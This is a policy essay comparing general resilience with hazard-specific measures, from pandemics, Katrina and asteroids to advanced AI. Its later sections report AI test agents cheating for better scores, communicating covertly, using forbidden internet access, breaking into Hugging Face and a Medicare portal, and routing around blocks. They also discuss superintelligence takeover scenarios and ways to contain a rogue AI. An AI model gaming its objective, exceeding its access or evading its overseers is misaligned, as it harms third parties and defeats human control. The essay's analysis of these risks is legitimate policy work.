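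Experience of SARS can't explain the whole gap. Taiwan is an island, which makes its borders easier to control. New Zealand, also an island nation, kept deaths very low even though it had no SARS outbreak and its pandemic plan was for influenza. Canada had 44 SARS deaths but did much worse than Taiwan. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* shows that 33 of the 34 nations in southeast Asia, east Asia and Oceania had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 than their level of development would predict. Most of them had little or no experience of SARS.

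Up to September 2021, according to Bollyky and colleagues, Taiwan and Vietnam prevented infections well but had a high death rate among people who caught the virus. Singapore and Iceland prevented infections well and also kept that death rate low.

Taiwan's preparation was, if anything, more narrowly aimed than Britain's, since it came from one outbreak of one type of virus. But the right target was hard to identify in advance. A British official in 2015 had good reasons to choose influenza, which had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Taiwan was lucky that the next pandemic resembled the outbreak it had prepared for. Contact tracing would have been less useful against a new influenza, which usually passes from one person to the next more quickly.

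The more useful lesson is probably to plan for a class of hazards, which is broader than Britain's old influenza strategy but far narrower than general resilience. The government does this now that it plans for all five routes by which diseases spread: air, touch, food or water, blood or sex, and insects or other carriers. A planner who prepares for each route doesn't have to guess which virus will come, but can still decide whether the country needs masks, clean water or insecticide.

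Measures that work only against disease would not help in other catastrophes, and the Cambridge researchers whose work Ord attached to his evidence warned that the next one could be a food shortage, a solar storm or a nuclear accident. The UK government now has general guidance on who makes decisions in a whole-system emergency and has drafted a separate operating plan for each catastrophic risk. This division seems sensible, though nobody will know how well it works until it is tested.

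### From terrorism to Hurricane Katrina

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States prepared too much for one hazard, terrorism. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed FEMA in 2003. Federal officials then wrote 15 scenarios to guide planning throughout the country, 12 of which were attacks. The Government Accountability Office reported in July 2005 that nearly three-quarters of the department's grants for emergency workers came from programmes that explicitly focused on terrorism.

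Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast that August. Floodwater covered most of New Orleans, and thousands of people waited for days without enough food or water. Estimates of the death toll range from about 1,400 to 1,800. Investigators from both houses of Congress found serious failures at every level of government, and the Senate's investigators thought the focus on terrorism had contributed to them.

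The Government Accountability Office had also found that 30 of the 36 capabilities on the department's list would be useful after both terrorist attacks and other disasters. Money spent preparing for terrorism should therefore have improved the response to a hurricane somewhat, and no doubt some of it did. The capabilities needed for the two kinds of disaster differed most on prevention.

Officials had foreseen a disaster like Hurricane Katrina. In July 2004 they held an exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which an imaginary storm flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. They hadn't finished the resulting plans when Katrina struck, partly because they had been short of money for follow-up meetings. Many of the deaths resulted from the collapse of floodwalls that the Army Corps of Engineers had designed badly. The floodwalls were a targeted measure, and after they failed, general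 crisis capacity didn't make up for the failure.

One part of that capacity worked very well. The Coast Guard rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people, using the boats, helicopters and crews it uses for every other sort of emergency. Its local commanders were used to acting without waiting for orders from Washington. The rescues are better evidence for crisis capacity than any of the country scores, because they show what people did with the equipment.

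Congress responded with the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. The act returned responsibility for preparedness to FEMA, protected the agency from being stripped of its functions again, and required it to plan for all hazards, an approach that President Trump later asked his officials to move away from. Most observers thought FEMA handled Hurricane Sandy in 2012 better than Katrina, but the storms, the cities and the governors were different, so it is hard to know how much the law helped.

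### How astronomers found the asteroids

Finding dangerous asteroids requires a dedicated search, and no number of spare emergency staff could replace it. In 1998, NASA agreed to find at least 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. Astronomers reached that goal slightly late, by about 2011, and have now found over 95 per cent. The search cost only about $4 million a year for most of its first decade.

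In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide will hit the Earth in an average century at 1 in 6,000. For the next hundred years he puts it at 1 in 120,000, because astronomers have calculated the paths of nearly all the large ones and none is on course to hit. The search lowered the estimate by showing where particular asteroids are going, and if one had been heading for the Earth, people would have had decades to respond.

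NASA has since shown that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's path. In September 2022, its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about 33 minutes, when NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success. The mission cost about $325 million. A kilometre-wide asteroid of the same density would have about 240 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same collision would barely affect its speed. To deflect it, engineers would need many years of warning, a much larger push, or both.

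Several things made the asteroid problem unusually easy. Astronomers could estimate how many large asteroids there were, so NASA could set a numerical target and measure progress toward it. Orbits follow well-understood physics and can be predicted for about a century. One agency could do most of the work without a treaty, and no industry stood to lose money. In 1994 people watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, which drew politicians' attention to the danger without killing anyone. Most importantly, asteroids don't adapt to countermeasures, whereas someone who wants to make a pathogen can look for a supplier that doesn't screen its orders.

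Even the asteroid programme became harder once astronomers had found the largest objects. In 2005 Congress asked NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but astronomers had found well under half by then. NASA is now building a space telescope for the search, at a cost of about $1.2 billion.

The gain was also small compared with the larger risks in Ord's table. Lowering the chance of an impact from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 120,000 removes about 0.016 percentage points. Even if every one of those impacts would have been an existential catastrophe (a large exaggeration), this would equal cutting the risk from engineered pandemics by about half a per cent. It was still an excellent bargain at $4 million a year. But a targeted measure can succeed completely against its own hazard and make little difference to total existential risk.

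### Disasters and catastrophes

The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, favoured general plans over a separate plan for each hazard. But in an essay on the lessons of Hurricane Katrina, he argued that a catastrophe is different in kind from a disaster, and that planners who treat it as a larger disaster will prepare for it badly.

In an ordinary disaster, most of the community still works. A tornado may destroy a few streets, but the fire station is standing, the mayor can work, and the next town can send ambulances. In a catastrophe, most of the buildings are damaged, including those that emergency workers need. Local officials are dead, injured or homeless, so their work goes undone, sometimes for months. Neighbouring towns can't help because they have been hit too. Schools, shops, transport and hospitals all stop at once. Quarantelli added that distant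 journalists and national politicians then have much more influence over events, since local people can no longer manage them.

His distinction explains why good results in ordinary disasters may not carry over to global catastrophes. The Coast Guard did so well in New Orleans partly because it could bring in aircraft and crews from the rest of the country, which was intact. After a global catastrophe, there might be no intact region to send help, and the capacity most likely to survive would be what communities could use on their own, such as food in local stores or a water supply that doesn't need the national grid.

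Covid-19 was global, but it doesn't settle whether general preparedness works, because nearly everything kept running. Excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 came to about 0.2 per cent of the world's population. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that the virus killed around 3.4 of every 1,000 people it infected. Hospitals were overwhelmed in places, but farmers kept farming, lorries kept moving, and scientists had a vaccine within a year. If a disease killed half the people it infected, nurses and power-station staff might refuse to come to work. Nobody knows whether trust between people would then matter more or less than it did in 2020.

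These cases can't show how much any measure lowers the risk of extinction. Humanity has survived every disaster in the record, so there is no extinction to compare them with, and a study of 183 countries can't show what would happen if all of them failed at once. Astronomers come closest to measuring the risk because they can calculate the chance of an impact without waiting for one, but even they have to guess how many people would survive it.

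The exercise that Congress required in 2022 might provide somewhat better evidence, because the assumptions Congress set for FEMA are close to Quarantelli's conditions for a catastrophe. The exercise could show which plans depend on help that nobody could send, though it can't show how frightened people would behave.

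## Does advanced AI change the answer?

A sufficiently capable AI system might read an emergency plan and look for a way round it, which no storm or virus can do. AI is also the largest risk in Ord's table, so the choice between general resilience and measures against particular hazards depends heavily on whether general resilience would help against AI.

### A threat that can plan

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three ways a catastrophe could reach everyone. A poison spread through the whole atmosphere would be everywhere that people could live, and a virus would travel with the people who carried it. The third way is agency risk, in which an attacker, either a person or a machine, deliberately tries to reach everybody. The attacker could find out how people plan to survive and act against those plans. In the formula p = c × g × e, such an attacker pushes e, the chance that resilience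 fails, towards 1, so a government would have to work on prevention or response.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues gave the example of an AI system that learns much faster than anyone foresaw and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. Such a system could block a refuge's air supply. But they suggested that measures which still work after infrastructure and social order have broken down, including refuges, might also help against a deliberate attacker.

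The strongest case for targeted AI policy comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its goals into it. The system may therefore end up with aims that nobody chose. They argue that a superintelligence (an AI much better than people at nearly every mental task) could pursue most such aims more easily if it took the resources people live on and removed anyone who might switch it off. They can't say how it would defeat humanity, but a chess beginner can likewise expect to lose to the best chess program without knowing which moves it will play.

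In the book's imagined example, an escaped AI system releases a virus that causes cancer, and people help the attacker by giving AI more computing power to develop treatments. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that only preventing superintelligence would be enough. They want an international ban, with monitoring of large collections of AI chips and a willingness to use force against violators.

Other researchers dispute almost every step. In a RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon asked whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule it out, but found that each would be extremely difficult. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, so the system would have to find and kill the survivors, and keep its own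 power and machines running without human workers. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could find methods no human analyst has thought of. Still, an AI system could be capable of killing millions of people but not everyone, and resilience would matter a great deal against such a system.

On Ord's figures, whether resilience works against AI changes the value of the broad measure by a factor of only about two. Taking 1 per cent off every risk in his table removes 0.19 percentage points of risk, or 0.09 if the measure does nothing about AI. If it helps with only a fifth of the AI risk, because that fifth comes from attacks people could survive, it removes 0.11. If the AI risk were three times as high, the factor would be more than four. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and expects it soon, has little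 reason to ask for broad measures.

### Defending against the attack, whoever is behind it

Most of the ways an AI system can hurt people are familiar, such as cyber attacks, pathogens, power grid failures and wars. A hospital with good backups can recover its records whether a criminal, a foreign government or an AI system scrambled them.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a general approach. Most AI policy is meant to control which systems developers build and who can use them. Adaptation instead means reducing the expected harm once a capability has spread to a given extent, by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, or remedying the damage. For example, if the danger is an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, police could deter the attackers (avoid), engineers could fix the weak software (defend), and the grid company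 could practise restarting after a total shutdown (remedy).

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on developers. They argue that controls become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. One of their three main examples is loss of control to AI decision-makers, so their idea of adaptation covers more than misuse by people.

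Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a similar case for what he calls "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he urged people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as clean indoor air, secure software and local power supplies. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he applied the idea to a well-known scenario in which AI takes over and wipes out humanity with biological weapons. Buterin objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that if AI were that capable in biology, other people could use it to detect and block new pathogens.

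That objection to the scenario is fair, but it assumes that defenders have enough time. Installing air filters in millions of buildings takes years, and an attacker needs only one route that is still open. Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he also considered a highly targeted AI policy, which would cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

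Many of these defences target a particular route of attack, whatever its source. An air filter is useful against airborne disease and almost nothing else. DNA synthesis screening would work just as well against a pathogen that an AI system had designed, so an advocate who asks for screening is also asking for a kind of AI policy.

Government security agencies already give advice along these lines. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) said that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack, and that stronger basic security would help organisations withstand and recover from such attacks. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the Australian government told its agencies that they didn't need the most advanced AI models to stay protected. Most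 of the advice in NCSC NZ's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, such as replacing old systems and reviewing incident and business continuity plans, would have been good advice twenty years ago.

### Plans for an AI emergency

A crisis plan written for AI is a third option, between general resilience and rules for developers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from RAND Europe, covers cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose system. A government can work out in advance who will detect the failure, warn people with the authority to act, and contain the system. The White House took a more modest step in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which recommended adding AI to the government's existing playbooks for cyber incidents.

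Containment may be the hardest part. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer considered three last resorts against a system that had spread around the world: disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. He found that they might well fail, and that the first two could themselves do terrible damage.

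General resilience would make at least one of those options easier to use. A government whose hospitals and food shops can't run for a week without the internet will hesitate to switch it off, perhaps until too late. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise making sure that a fast-spreading disaster can't disable the response to it. Their example is that nobody should keep the plan for a power cut on a computer. For the same reason, a plan for a rogue AI system should probably be on paper.

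The next table sorts some possible harms by what could stop or limit them. The entries are judgements, with less evidence for those further down.

| Harm | General resilience | AI-specific crisis plan | Rules for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to attack a power grid | Could prevent or limit much of the damage | Helps a little, by spreading warnings | Help if the criminals use a model its developer controls |
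| Someone uses AI to design a pathogen | Could slow the outbreak, alongside biosecurity measures | Helps a little | Could block some users |
| AI raises the chance of a great-power war | Helps survivors, but does little to prevent war | A line for urgent calls between governments might help | Do little unless they cover military systems |
| A developer's agents break into other people's computers | Protects some of the victims | Helps if it says who can order the agents shut down | Could prevent it or make the developer notice sooner |
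| An escaped system copies itself across many networks | Makes a shutdown easier to bear | Essential | Could prevent the escape |
| People gradually hand over decisions they can't take back | Helps if staff can still do the work | Does little, since there is no obvious emergency | Help in part |
| A superintelligence sets out to kill everyone | Probably fails | Might work very early | Work only if they stop anyone from building it |

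### The attack on Hugging Face

The fourth row is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves.) *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI had set the agents very hard cyber security problems, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many of them looked for the answers on other people's computers.

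OpenAI could have noticed much earlier. One agent left a message for others on 12 May, and an internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access later that month. But the leaders who dealt with a related fault in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back online.

The break-in at Hugging Face began within days, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

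Ordinary incident response therefore did much of its job. Hugging Face spotted an intruder and cut off stolen access without knowing that the intruder was an AI system. But it couldn't turn the agents off. Between 13 and 19 July they were moving through OpenAI's own networks, where they gained full control of a research cluster. Only OpenAI could stop the attack at its source, and it didn't know that the attack was coming from its own agents until several days after Hugging Face had gone public.

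OpenAI found that the main cause was agents cheating to get a better score, and that the agents often got in each other's way. That is far from agency risk. But the agents quickly found another route after OpenAI closed the first one, which is worrying because a flood blocked by a wall doesn't change course in order to reach the town.

Some of this account relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements. The company asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warning signs of May and June.

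### The Medicare portal

A smaller breach in Australia is a better test of government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of emails and texts, which a minister released to Parliament, to reconstruct what followed. The table divides that time into four periods, using Australian dates.

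| Period | Length | What took the time | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet found the breach, and nor had the government | Closer monitoring by the developer or the agency |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew, but told nobody in the government | A legal deadline for reporting |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | OpenAI's email waited in a public inbox for about 36 hours, then staff checked the claim | Better ordinary incident response |
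| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | The news had not reached the Prime Minister's office or the AI Safety Institute | A crisis plan that says whom to call |

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took it offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. A law requiring OpenAI to report within three days of finding out would have cut that delay by about 26 days. The longest delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach, and a reporting rule can't make a company report what it hasn't noticed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. He also said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, and had learned that it is better to warn people with partial information.

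General preparedness was poor as well. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal was an old system that the government now wants to replace. The Australian National Audit Office had found in an earlier audit that Services Australia's management of cyber incidents was only partly effective. The Five Eyes statement on basic security is dated 22 June, three days after the breach, when nobody in the Australian government yet knew about it. The measures it recommends might have kept the agent out if they had been in place a year earlier.

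Ordinary security might have prevented the breach, but the duties missing afterwards were mostly specific to AI. OpenAI had no clear legal duty to tell Australia. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify, and said they would welcome a law. The case shows how slow a warning can be. It doesn't show how a government would cope with a serious attack, because the harm was small and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

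### What Australia did next

According to Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?*, the Australian government dropped its plan for mandatory AI "guardrails" in December 2025 and decided to rely on existing law. Advocates had been warning that existing law wouldn't be enough. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) describes an exercise in which the vast majority of 64 experts found current laws inadequate for all five AI threats they assessed. The report's lead author, Greg Sadler, complained that nobody was in charge of the broader risks from general-purpose AI.

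On 10 November 2026, less than a year after dropping the guardrails, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a new AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that he accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and was considering six obligations for developers, including security controls, rapid notification of incidents and independent evaluation of models. The Medicare breach looks like a typical focusing event, in which an incident too small to hurt anyone advanced a targeted measure further than the experts had.

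The promises are weaker than they sound. The review recommends that officials "consider" mandatory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review sets no rule or start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and hasn't published the review's findings.

The review also asks officials to explore a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had warned that blame gives people a reason to hide a risk as well as a reason to avoid causing one. The review's suggestion of legal protection for developers who disclose incidents and near misses may help with this. Australia would probably need both the offence and the protection, because a company that could be prosecuted for a breach only it knows about has a reason to keep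 quiet.

Advocates don't always have to choose between AI-specific and all-hazards measures. *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, a set of recommendations on Australian cyber security law, called for an AI Safety Institute before the country had one. It also called for an all-hazards national risk assessment that included future risks from AI, and for adding "AI crises" to an official explanation of the law that listed terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires. Adding those two words takes little effort and makes clear to officials that a general emergency power covers AI.

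### Short and long timelines

How long governments have to prepare is very unclear. Forecasts current in late 2026 differ by decades, partly because they concern different events:

- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60 per cent, according to The Decoder in May 2026.
- Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032, as of July 2026.
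- The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong track records. Both figures assume that AGI arrives this century, and the institute's definition is demanding: AI has to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Clark's company builds such systems, which gives him unusual knowledge and possibly a bias. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A government can't sensibly plan for just one of these dates.

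A risk office that opens in 2027 and takes ten years to become effective would be ready in 2037. That is five years too late if the Metaculus forecast is right, and ten or more years early if the institute's is. Slow targeted measures have the same problem; Australia's bill, for example, has not yet reached Parliament. If dangerous systems could arrive by 2030, it is more useful to ask for things a government can do in months, such as setting up a staffed contact point for AI incidents, setting a reporting deadline, or running an exercise in which ministers have to decide whether to cut off a data centre.

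Longer timelines allow more time for broad measures, and they also favour them because the longer a capability exists, the more people are likely to have it. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to match its July agents soon. As capabilities spread, a rule that binds a few large companies would cover a shrinking share of the danger, while a secure power grid would protect people whoever had the capability. Regulating five companies is much more worthwhile if only those five have the most dangerous systems.

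### When the rules fail

Advocates of resilience also argue that strict AI rules are unlikely to be adopted. Low odds alone don't rule out asking for a ban, because it could reduce risk much more than a broad measure would. Suppose an international ban would remove half of Ord's 10 per cent AI risk, and a campaign for it has a 1 per cent chance of success. The campaign is then worth an expected reduction of 0.05 percentage points. A campaign for the broad measure described earlier, the one worth 0.11 points, would be worth almost the same, about 0.055 points, if it had a 50 per cent chance. These chances of success are invented, and a campaign for the ban with a 5 per cent chance would be worth more than four times as much as the broad one.

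Resilience also has some value as insurance, because it doesn't depend on the rules working. If the ban fails, or a company breaks it, a country with spare hospital staff, stored food and a grid that engineers can restart by hand is better prepared for whatever follows. Modest rules can fail as well. The White House accord with AI companies is voluntary, and OpenAI's agents got out despite the company's own safeguards.

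General resilience helps only if people survive the failure of prevention. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would survive a failed ban, and every hour a campaigner spent on food reserves would have been better spent on the ban. If AI turns out to be mainly a new source of cyber attacks and epidemics, food reserves and hospital staff could save a great many lives. Someone who is unsure between these views can reasonably put some work into resilience, but has to decide how much of a small campaign's time to take away from prevention.
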